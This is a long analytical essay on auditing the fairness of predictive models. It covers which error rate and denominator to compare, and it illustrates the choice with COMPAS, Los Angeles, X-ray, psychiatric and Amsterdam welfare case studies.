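When a model informs detention decisions, a false positive can harm the defendant, who may be detained needlessly, while a false negative can harm the victim of any new crime the released defendant commits. Comparing false-negative rates across groups of defendants does not show which groups those victims belong to. ProPublica's error tables, for example, contain no information about victims. An auditor who wants to know whether missed cases harm some communities more than others needs data on victims.

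False alarms can also hurt third parties. Hospitals use sepsis models to alert staff to patients who may have a life-threatening reaction to infection. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that in septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%, so they give priority to missed cases. But staff who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore alerts, which can harm a later patient whose alert is genuine. Roy and colleagues therefore compare missed-case rates at a fixed alarm rate, so that nobody can make the model look better just by making it raise more alarms.

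The hardest case in their paper is a model that predicts death in hospital. A high score can bring closer monitoring or an earlier transfer to intensive care. It can also prompt doctors to talk to the family about the goals of treatment, and for a patient who would have survived, that conversation may come too early. Calling the model either punitive or assistive would hide one of these effects. It is better to classify each action separately, and to examine false negatives for the monitoring and false positives for the conversations.

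### Who should classify the action

The organisation that runs a model knows most about what happens after it flags someone, but it also has a reason to describe its actions as helpful. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that designing these systems involves value judgements about which properties matter, and they criticise the field for developing most of its measures in isolation from policy and civil society. An auditor who accepts the organisation's description without questioning it also accepts the value judgements behind it.

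Which error harms the people affected is partly an empirical question. Rodolfa and colleagues say they assume that extra attention from the City Attorney's Office will benefit the people flagged. They base this on conversations with the office and on research about people who cycle through the courts, and they say a working programme should test the assumption rigorously and regularly. If it proved false, they would want to review the ethics of the whole project. The choice of error depends on the same assumption, because people the model misses lose nothing if the programme doesn't work.

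The choice also depends on how people experience the action and how much weight each harm deserves. In Los Angeles, the university's data scientists and the office's policymakers decided how to weigh efficiency against fairness in a series of detailed discussions. Policymakers also helped design the Fairness Tree. Policymakers have the authority to make these choices but are rarely the people the model flags.

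The City of Amsterdam's handbook advises model builders to include a representative sample of the people whom the model may affect. These people discuss with data scientists and decision-makers how each type of error could harm individuals, groups and society. The handbook also suggests showing them simulated results with different numbers of errors for different groups, because a concrete disparity is easier to judge than a definition. If the discussion produces more than one aim, the handbook advises giving each aim its own measure and keeping the results separate.

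Consultation may not produce a choice between false positives and false negatives. The handbook cites 2019 research by Srivastava and colleagues to support the claim that equal selection rates come closest to most people's idea of fairness. Someone who holds that view might reject both error rates as measures. So I think it is more useful to ask affected people what a wrong flag or a missed case would do to them than to ask which measure they prefer. They know these effects from experience, and the auditor can work out the measure from their answers. If they and the operator still disagree about whether an action counts as help, the auditor should record the disagreement and report both rates.

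It also helps to write down the harm next to the name of the measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a developer can equalise a rate by making the better-served group worse off, which they call levelling down. In cancer screening, a model could reach equal recall by missing more cancers in the group where it used to find most of them. The gap would close, but more people would go without treatment. Recording the harm as an undetected cancer makes it clear that this result is not an improvement.

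### When a rule fixes the measure

Sometimes the auditor cannot choose the metric because regulations prescribe it. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law calls for a test of the tool's "disparate impact", which could mean several things. The city's consumer and worker protection department then specified the calculations in its *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. An audit of a tool that selects candidates must calculate the selection rate for each sex and race or ethnicity category, along with an impact ratio that compares that rate with the rate of the most-selected category.

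Neither the selection rate nor the impact ratio measures errors. Under the punitive/assistive rule, an interview is a benefit, so an auditor with a free choice would look for qualified applicants whom the tool rejected. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 40 of them qualified, and the tool selects 30 from each group. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if 28 of those selected from the first group are qualified and only 18 of those from the second, the tool has rejected 30% of the qualified applicants in the first group and 55% in the second.

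The rule sets a minimum, so an auditor can add error rates to the required figures if the employer has the data. The city has struggled to enforce even that minimum. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", citing problems with how the department handled complaints and checked employers' compliance.

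## Choosing what the errors are divided by

An auditor comparing false positives or false negatives still has to decide what to divide them by. The false-positive and false-negative rates divide by the number of people who had a given actual outcome, while the false discovery and false omission rates divide by the number the model flagged or didn't flag. The choice can reverse the finding about which group fared worse.

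### Innocent people in jail, and people in jail who are innocent

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the false-positive rate to the share of innocent people who are in jail, and the false discovery rate to the share of people in jail who are innocent. In their table of fairness measures, both rates have the same justification, that most of the harm comes from false positives, and the same example, police mistaking someone for a person of interest. So an auditor who knows which error does the harm still has to choose the denominator.

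Suppose a court deals with two groups of 1,000 defendants. In each group it jails 80% of those who would reoffend and 10% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| In jail, would reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| In jail, would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 11.1% | 33.3% |

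Group B has more people whom the court can jail by mistake and fewer whom it can jail correctly, so a larger share of its prisoners are there wrongly. For a group with base rate b,

true positives ÷ false positives = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same recall and the same false-positive rate, their false discovery rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

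In the COMPAS data, the denominator reverses the result for both kinds of error. These rates come from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 1.91 |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% | 0.91 |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 0.59 |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% | 1.21 |

*Bias and Fairness*, a worked example for the Aequitas toolkit, applies the usual band of 0.8 to 1.25 to these ratios. The false discovery and false omission rates pass, but the false-positive and false-negative rates fail. According to the lecture slides *Bias and fairness of ML models*, ProPublica focused on the false-positive and false-negative rates, and Northpointe replied with the false discovery rate.

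The reversal would also occur if COMPAS flags were used to offer support. White defendants fare worse on false-negative rates, but Black defendants fare worse on false omission rates.

### Whose complaint each rate supports

Each rate is evidence for a different person's complaint.

| Rate | Who might complain | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Someone who would not have reoffended | "People like me are more likely to be jailed if they belong to my group." |
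| False discovery rate | Someone in jail, or a judge relying on the flags | "A flag is less reliable when it falls on this group." |
| False-negative rate | Someone who needs help | "People in need are more likely to be missed if they belong to my group." |
| False omission rate | Someone refused help, or an official relying on the refusals | "More of the people turned away from this group needed help." |

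Mitchell and colleagues associate rates divided by outcome with the people who have that outcome, and rates divided by decision with the decision-maker. When deciding, a judge knows whether the model flagged a defendant but not what the defendant will do, so the judge can group people only by the flag.

For an audit of harm to the people scored, dividing by outcome is the better default. Suppose the court in the example jails 40 more people from group B, all of whom would have reoffended. The false discovery rate falls from 33.3% to 28.6%, even though the same 80 people are still wrongly jailed. The false-positive rate correctly stays at 10%.

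The false-positive rate has its own weakness, which is that it depends on whom the agency chooses to score. If the court also scored 800 people from group B who were never going to reoffend, and flagged none of them, the rate would halve to 5% with the same 80 people in jail. An auditor should therefore check that the agency chose whom to score in the same way for every group. (Dividing by everyone in the group, which the City of Amsterdam's handbook also allows, has the same weakness.)

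### A programme that could help 150 people

The choice is harder when a programme can help only a tiny share of those who need it. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model for an unnamed large US city, though the details match the Los Angeles programme of advance support plans. The model ranked about 400,000 people by their risk of returning, and the city could help 150 of them. The base rate was 4.4%, so about 17,600 people returned. The model's precision was 73%, so about 110 of the 150 places went to people who returned.

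The exact counts that Rodolfa and colleagues report for the first half of 2017 give this table:

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 109 | 41 | 150 |
| **Not flagged** | 18,265 | 397,199 | 415,464 |
| **Total** | 18,374 | 397,240 | 415,614 |

The model's false-negative rate was 99.4%. Even a perfect model, which would have filled all 150 places with people who returned, would have had a rate of 99.2%. Every racial group with available figures had a rate above 99%, so the ratio between any two groups' rates was close to 1.

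Saleiro and colleagues had classified the programme as assistive, which meant auditing it for false negatives. They judged the false-negative rate unsuitable for a programme that chose 150 people out of 400,000, so they compared false omission rates instead. These were 5.6% for African Americans, 4.4% for Hispanic people and 3.5% for white people. The African American rate was 1.6 times the white rate, and they reported this as a bias in the model.

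### Why the false omission rate nearly equals the base rate

That conclusion does not hold up, because the model had almost no influence on the false omission rate. If a model flags a share s of a group,

false omission rate = (base rate − s × precision) ÷ (1 − s)

When s is close to zero, the right side is close to the base rate. The model flagged 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of white people. With shares that small, whatever the model's precision, a false omission rate of 5.6% for African Americans implies a base rate between 5.60% and 5.65%, and 3.5% for white people implies one between 3.50% and 3.53%. The city would have found practically the same gap if it had chosen the 150 people at random or cancelled the programme.

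Giving African Americans every place would hardly have changed the gap either. They made up 33% of the list, or about 50 people. Those 50 were 0.055% of their group, so the group had roughly 90,000 members. If all 150 places had gone to African Americans who did return, the group's false omission rate would have fallen only to about 5.5%. Lowering it to 3.5% would have taken about 2,000 correctly assigned places, 13 times the size of the programme.

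Rodolfa and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Aequitas, later rejected the measure. They call equal false omission rates "not meaningful" for such a small programme, because the rates nearly match each group's base rate. Their figures support this. One of their options set recall targets in proportion to base rates, at 1.04% for Black people and 0.66% for white people. The ratio of those targets is 1.58, close to the 1.6 that the earlier audit had treated as a disparity in the model.

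Saleiro and colleagues also reported that the city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had recently been in contact with the system, was more biased on false omission rates than the model was. Any two lists of 150 names would give nearly the same rates, so this is little reason to prefer the model. (The model's precision is a much better reason, since the old method's was 43%.)

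The gap between 5.6% and 3.5% still means that a larger share of African Americans in Los Angeles were going to return and get no help, which is a good argument for a bigger programme.

The false omission rate becomes more useful as a programme reaches more of the people in need. The HIV clinic in the Aequitas audits could help 10% of its patients, and about 10% of appointments had no follow-up, so a very good model could have brought the rate close to zero. Switching from clinicians' rules to the audited model lowered the rate from 10.7% to 8.6% for white patients and from 7.7% to 7.2% for African American patients.

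### Comparing recall when few people can be helped

In a small programme, a ratio of recalls is far more useful than a ratio of false-negative rates. In Los Angeles, recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest recall.

| | Highest group | White people | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.15 points | 1.23 |
| False-negative rate | 99.19% | 99.34% | 0.15 points | 0.998 |

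If the model had flagged no one in some group, that group's false-negative rate would be 100%. The ratio of that rate to the white rate would be 1.007, which passes any test an auditor is likely to use, even though the group's recall ratio would be zero.

When screening finds nearly all cases in every group, the ratio of true-positive rates can hide a large difference in missed cases. If cancer screening finds 99% of cases in one group and 96% in another, that ratio is 0.97, although the second group has four times the rate of missed cancers. An auditor who reports a ratio should use the true-positive rate or the false-negative rate, whichever is closer to zero.

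Comparing groups by recall also changes who appears badly served in Los Angeles. A group's recall equals its selection rate times its precision, divided by its base rate. African Americans were about twice as likely as white people to be flagged, and their base rate was about 1.6 times as high. If precision was similar for the two groups, African Americans had slightly higher recall, even though they had fared worst in the audit of false omission rates. Rodolfa and colleagues found similar recall for Black and white people and considerably lower recall for Hispanic people.

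These ratios are based on very few people. About 15 people on the list in the Aequitas audit (10%) were white, and perhaps a dozen of them were correctly listed. One more correct listing would have raised recall for white people from 0.66% to about 0.72%. Auditors of a programme this small should repeat the comparison over several periods before relying on a ratio like 1.23.

### What equal recall costs

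Rodolfa and colleagues then worked out how to equalise recall across groups. Their procedure ranks the people in each group by score and calculates, at each position, the share of that group's returning people found so far. It merges the lists in order of that share and selects people from the top until all the places are full. This works because recall never falls as the agency goes further down a list. The procedure requires known outcomes, so the researchers used the latest completed period to decide how many places each group should get in the next one.

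With 150 places, equalising recall lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct names to 106. To avoid taking a place from anyone, the city could instead expand the programme to 218 people and bring every group up to about 0.81%.

The researchers also offered the city the option of setting each group's recall in proportion to its base rate. If the help works equally well for everyone, equal recall reduces returns by the same proportion in every group and leaves the disparity between groups unchanged. Higher recall for groups with higher base rates would narrow it. This option also required either a loss of two percentage points of precision or an expansion to 228 people. Both options use a different threshold for each racial group, and legal scholars disagree about whether US law allows that.

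A follow-up study suggests that the loss of precision is also small outside Los Angeles. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested the same kind of adjustment on four problems with limited places: mental health outreach to people released from jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San Jose; school dropout in El Salvador; and requests for classroom funding on a US charity's website. Without adjustment, every model had a substantial gap in recall. In Johnson County, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Adjusting the thresholds brought the ratio between the two groups' recall close to 1 on later data, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

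A fair allocation loses little precision when many more people need help than the programme can reach and the model ranks them well, because the next person on an under-served group's list is then nearly as likely to have the outcome as the person who loses a place. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) found that the loss depends heavily on these conditions. On four of its six datasets, including COMPAS, the loss was greatest when the share of people selected was low. At very low selection rates, the loss was negligible only if the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough.

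Precision may also understate what is lost. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial in Johnson County, where staff could contact 100 people a month. Outreach worked best for the people at highest risk, more than half of whom returned to jail within a year. Recall counts every missed person equally, so it does not measure the benefit lost when an outreach place moves from someone at very high risk to someone at slightly lower risk.

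Requiring equal recall can also greatly reduce the number of people in need that a programme reaches when the model predicts need much more accurately in one group than in another. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) that this loss has no upper limit. Suppose a programme has 22 places for two groups, each with 1,000 members, 100 of whom are in need. The model identifies people in need perfectly in the first group but does no better than chance in the second, where one place in ten reaches someone in need.

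| How the programme assigns places | First group | Second group | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 22 places | 0 places | 22 |
| Equal selection rates | 11 places | 11 places | About 12 |
| Equal recall | 2 places | 20 places | 4 |

Equalizing recall gives most of the places to the group the model has the least information about. Of the 22 places, 18 go to people who don't need them, and this loss grows as the need becomes rarer.

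Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a criterion called achievable equal opportunity, which uses a different denominator. It counts only the people in need whom the programme could have reached by giving all its places to their group. In the example, that is 22 people in the first group and about two in the second. If each group gets 11 places, the programme reaches half of the achievable number in both.

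This is a sensible way to assign places but a risky measure for an audit. The model may have little information about the second group because the agency kept poor records on it, and the new denominator would then make the agency's neglect look like equal treatment. An auditor who uses this measure should also report ordinary recall.

### A rule for capacity and viewpoint

An auditor can choose the denominator in four steps.

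1. Divide the number of places by the number of people expected to have the outcome. The result, up to 100%, is the highest recall any model could achieve. It was 0.8% in Los Angeles and about 100% at the HIV clinic.
2. If the action is assistive and that ceiling is low, compare groups by their ratio of recalls. If the programme actually reaches most people in need, compare false-negative rates.
3. If the action is punitive, compare false-positive rates, and print the false discovery rate next to them when the model flags few people. If a court had jailed the 150 people on the Los Angeles list, it would have wrongly jailed only 1 in 9,700 of those who were not going to return, but 27% of the people in jail would have been there wrongly.
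4. If the question is how far an official can rely on the model's answer, use the false discovery rate for flags and the false omission rate for people not flagged. Compare each group's false omission rate with its base rate first. If they are almost the same, a gap between groups is not evidence about the model.

The first step has to use the programme's actual capacity. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) found that raising the share of people a programme could flag from 10% to 30% increased average recall from 25.5% to 52.5%, across 9,000 combinations of models and settings. If an agency's recall improves after its budget grows, the extra places may explain all of the improvement. An auditor should therefore compare two models using the same number of places for each.

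The available data may narrow the choice further, since an agency that learns outcomes only for the people it flags can calculate the false discovery rate but not the other three rates.

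## What audits found when they chose one error

Researchers and city officials have made these choices with real data. Two research teams looked for disease that chest X-ray models missed. A Toronto team measured both kinds of error in predictions of aggression on psychiatric wards. Amsterdam officials looked for welfare applicants whom a model would wrongly flag for investigation.

### Disease that X-ray models missed

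In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on public collections of X-rays to predict the label "no finding". No hospital was using these models. The researchers wanted to see which patients would be worse off if a hospital used them for triage, so they compared the share of each group's sick patients whom the models labelled "no finding".

The 707,626 X-rays, of 129,819 patients, came from a Boston hospital, Stanford, and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a research hospital. The models' only input was the images, and the researchers used one threshold for all groups. Only the Boston collection included race and insurance, which the hospital had recorded only for patients admitted to intensive care. The comparisons by race therefore leave out about 100,000 X-rays of patients seen only in the emergency department.

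In the Boston images, the model missed disease more often in female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. It was higher in Hispanic women than in white women, and some of the highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

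By age and sex, the results for all the collections were:

| Images | Groups with the most missed disease | Groups with the fewest false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Female; aged 0–20 | Female; aged 0–20 |
| Stanford | Female; aged 20–40 | Female; aged 20–40 |
| NIH | Male; aged over 80 | Male; aged 0–20 |
| All three combined | Female; aged 0–20 | Female; aged 0–20 |

The NIH results differ, perhaps because its doctors admit only people whose illnesses they are studying, and because the test data included few patients over 80.

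The two columns of groups are almost the same, which the researchers took as evidence that the errors were not just noise. A model that was only worse at reading one group's X-rays would make more mistakes of both kinds in that group. Here, the groups with the most missed disease had the fewest false alarms, so the model's errors in those groups were skewed towards "healthy".

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated the false discovery rate, which is the share of "no finding" results that are wrong. It tended to favour women over men and younger patients over older ones, the reverse of the main result. They put this down to younger patients being much less likely to be ill. Some invented figures show how that works, with 1,000 patients in each group:

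| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 200 | 600 |
| Sick, labelled "no finding" | 60 | 90 |
| Healthy, labelled "no finding" | 720 | 300 |
| Share of sick patients missed | 30% | 15% |
| Share of "no finding" results that are wrong | 7.7% | 23.1% |

A clinician can trust a "no finding" result more when the patient is young, but the model is twice as likely to miss a sick patient who is young. The miss rate matters more for triage, because correctly labelling hundreds of healthy 19-year-olds doesn't help a sick one.

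### The same question for a newer kind of model

The 2021 models learned from disease labels, most of which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. A vision-language model can learn from the images and the text of the reports without labels, so in theory it has less opportunity to absorb biases from the labelling. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reduced bias in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, mainly using CheXzero. To check an image for pneumonia, they compared how well it matched the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

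They expected hospitals to use such models for screening or triage, so they too looked for sick people whom the model classified as healthy. They did this by comparing false-negative rates for each disease and false-positive rates for "no finding", where the positive class is healthy patients.

The researchers used about 859,000 images from the three American sources and from hospitals in Spain and Vietnam. In the Boston images, the model missed disease more often in women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and more often still in Black women. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

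The test on the Spanish images covered 48 findings. For 31 of them, the false-negative rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points, and the widest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. For 45, the rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 points.

The age gap reached 100 points for one finding, a tracheostomy tube, meaning the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. A surgeon inserts this breathing tube through the neck, and staff can see it without an X-ray, so a model that misses it doesn't delay treatment. The researchers' reason for counting false negatives therefore applies to nodules but not to these tubes. Only 163 images showed a tube, and about 14 of them came from 18-to-40-year-olds if that group's share was the same as in the whole collection.

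Yang and colleagues also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. The model ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938 for three conditions, and its accuracy was comparable to or better than the radiologists'. But for all three conditions, its false-negative rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did.

That comparison is less certain than its P-values make it look. The paper reports values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which seem too small for 666 images. The researchers probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as new data, in which case more resamples would shrink the P-values without adding any patients. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection show Black patients. At that share, the test set would have about 36 such images, and only those that show the disease count towards a false-negative rate. The results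 from Boston and Spain are based on far more images, so they are better evidence that the gaps are real.

Training without labels did not reliably narrow the gaps. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional model on the Boston images, which it was trained on. On the other four collections, the conventional model generally had smaller gaps. Adding the patient's group to the sentence, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for "no finding" and lung opacity, but not for pneumonia.

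False alarms again ran the other way. Groups with more missed disease had fewer healthy patients whom the model called sick.

Both X-ray studies measured missed disease on the grounds that it is worse than a false alarm, but neither set its threshold to reflect that. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate, which gives the two error rates equal weight. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maximised the F1 score, which balances precision against recall and takes no account of which error does more harm. A hospital that shared the researchers' concern would choose a threshold that gave more false alarms but missed fewer sick patients in every group. The gaps between groups could then be larger or smaller than the published ones.

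### Predicted aggression on psychiatric wards

It is harder to say whether a flag helps or harms a patient on a psychiatric ward. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* (2026) describes a model that predicts aggressive incidents from patients' electronic health records. Developers intend such models to support risk assessment and de-escalation, in which staff try to calm a patient before anyone gets hurt. If a flag leads only to de-escalation, it mostly helps, and the patients the model misses lose out. But staff who expect violence may also watch a patient more closely, or use restraint or seclusion sooner, which could seriously harm a calm patient whom the model wrongly flagged.

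The researchers examined both errors rather than choosing one. They tested for equalized odds by comparing false-positive rates and recall by race or ethnicity, gender, citizenship, housing and how the patient had come to the hospital. Their data covered 17,703 patients who received acute care at a large Toronto psychiatric hospital between January 2016 and May 2022. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.812.

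False-positive rates were higher for Middle Eastern and Black patients, for men, for people brought in by police, and for people in unstable or supportive housing. Middle Eastern men had the highest rate of any combination of ethnicity and gender.

The researchers warn that racial profiling by police can become embedded in the data. If police took Black people to hospital in milder cases than they did white people, arriving with police would be a weaker sign of danger for Black patients. A model that learned one general pattern would still treat it as equally serious for everyone, so it would flag more Black patients who were calm.

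Recall also differed significantly between groups. If the model catches a larger share of aggressive incidents in a group with many false alarms, it gives that group higher scores overall, and a ward that used flags only to offer support would reach more of the group's patients who needed it. If the model catches a smaller share, the group does worse on both errors, however the ward uses the flags.

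The false-positive rate also depends on whether an audit counts days or patients. The data contain 42,719 observation days, about 2.4 per patient. If the model makes a new prediction each day, a daily false-positive rate understates a patient's chance of being wrongly flagged at some point during a stay. At an illustrative rate of 5% a day, a patient who stays calm for three days has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming each day's error is independent. A small gap between groups in the daily rate would grow over a longer stay.

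The model's gaps resemble those found in human judgement. Psychiatric News (2024) reports a separate study of 7,424 patients at Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, in which Dharma and colleagues found that nurses rated the risk of aggression less accurately for Black patients, people brought in by police and people in supported or unstable housing. Accuracy combines both errors, so this result alone doesn't show whether nurses overestimated or underestimated the risk for these patients. It does suggest that a hospital that relied on its nurses instead of the model would still get less accurate ratings for many of the same groups.

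### Wrongful investigations in Amsterdam

Unlike the X-ray models, Amsterdam's Smart Check was tied to a specific action. The city designed it to flag welfare applications that were "investigation-worthy", meaning likely to contain a significant error. Caseworkers already did this first screening by hand. The city hoped the model would flag fewer applications than they did, and that a larger share of the flagged applications would contain errors.

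According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's official description of the model, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. A flag therefore did not lead directly to a refusal, but the investigation itself could be a burden. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced, while payments were delayed. More than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

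The city therefore chose to compare false positives divided by the number of people in each group, so that each group would bear an equal share of unjustified investigations. The Fairness Tree recommends the same measure for a punitive action when the concern is for everyone in the group. The city also considered the false discovery rate but rejected it as too focused on the model's efficiency.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the first version of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. The false-negative rates below are calculated from the published percentages.

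| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.53 |
| False positives ÷ group size | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.29 |
| False-positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.84 |
| False-negative rate | 41% | 56% | 0.73 |

The city measured wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants in each group, and by that measure non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Their false-positive rate, which is calculated only among applicants with nothing to investigate, was 70% higher. The city's measure made the gap look smaller because it equals the false-positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, which was 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants.

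Even complete success on the city's measure would have left a gap in false-positive rates. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, matching the Dutch figure. Among applicants who had filled in the form correctly, it would still have flagged 34% of those who weren't Dutch for investigation, against 26% of those who were.

False negatives showed the opposite disparity, with the model missing 56% of Dutch applications that needed investigating and 41% of non-Dutch ones. Missing these applications can hurt the applicant as well as the city, because someone who receives too much money may have to pay it back. The city listed preventing debt as one purpose of the model and projected that it would save up to 125 people from debt collection. The city still had good reason to put false positives first, since a wrongly flagged applicant faced an intrusive and unnecessary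 investigation.

These rates describe a set of applications with an unusually high share of investigation-worthy cases. The percentages imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were investigation-worthy, whereas the city's caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the wider population of beneficiaries. The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and had labelled more than half of them investigation-worthy.

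### What reweighting changed

The first tests also showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count more than others in training. Among cases worth investigating, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. This weakened the association between non-Western nationality and errors in the training data.

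On test data, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents had already faced a higher false-positive rate than other applicants, and their disadvantage increased. According to the Pulitzer Center, a city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

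When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on every fairness measure, but some gaps can shrink together. Non-Dutch applicants had both a higher false-positive rate and a higher selection rate, so flagging fewer of them could narrow both gaps. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off between fairness measures when it calls it mathematically guaranteed and compares it to a game of whack-a-mole.

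### What happened in the live pilot

The city tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications in mid-2023, and the direction of the bias reversed.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch applicants more often wrongly flagged | Women more often wrongly flagged |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch more often, by about 30% | Men more often, by 14% |
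| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men more often, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch more often | Women more often, by 22% |

The gap between men and women is more surprising, because the city had not tried to adjust for sex. Chance may account for some of it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would produce a gap of 22% or more only about one time in 200.

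The pilot was also inefficient, according to the journalists, because the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. The model had learned from cases in which errors were common, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the journalists found the reversal between groups harder to explain.

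The city's own account is more favourable. According to a project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about false positives. If the model flagged more people and its flags were about as reliable as before, it must have wrongly flagged more people too. The journalists' version seems more credible because they published the counts for each group that they worked from, while the summary gives no figures. Their data had problems, though, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analysis. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis, given that the pilot had 1,600 applications.

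### What welfare recipients' representatives objected to

The city had consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the model to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three objections. It considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of likely fraud. It thought the city was using too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. And it was worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. The city responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables that might discriminate. It also took more care to justify its use of personal data, and went ahead with the pilot despite the council's objections.

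In the second objection, the council wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made the model "disproportionate". Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 18 of those and 10% of the rest. Of the 115 people it flags, 97 have committed no fraud. (Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so its flags would have been right more often than this.) Equal false-positive rates across groups would spread those 97 investigations evenly but wouldn't justify any of them.

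The council thought the city should not be scoring applicants in this way at all, and none of the three objections was that the city should compare a different error. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters that the council had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory. The council therefore did not see the finding that caseworkers were biased as an argument for the model.

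### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the city, recommended that it end the project. He argued that the model would unavoidably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He had earlier warned that reweighting by nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off even if migrants as a whole were treated equally.

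Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city council agreed with the alderman's decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

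The decision returned the work to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision, because that process had its own biases. He has a point, but the pilot gave the city little reason to expect the model to do better. The model seemed to disadvantage the same groups as the caseworkers, and it flagged more people.

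### Whether each reason fitted the action

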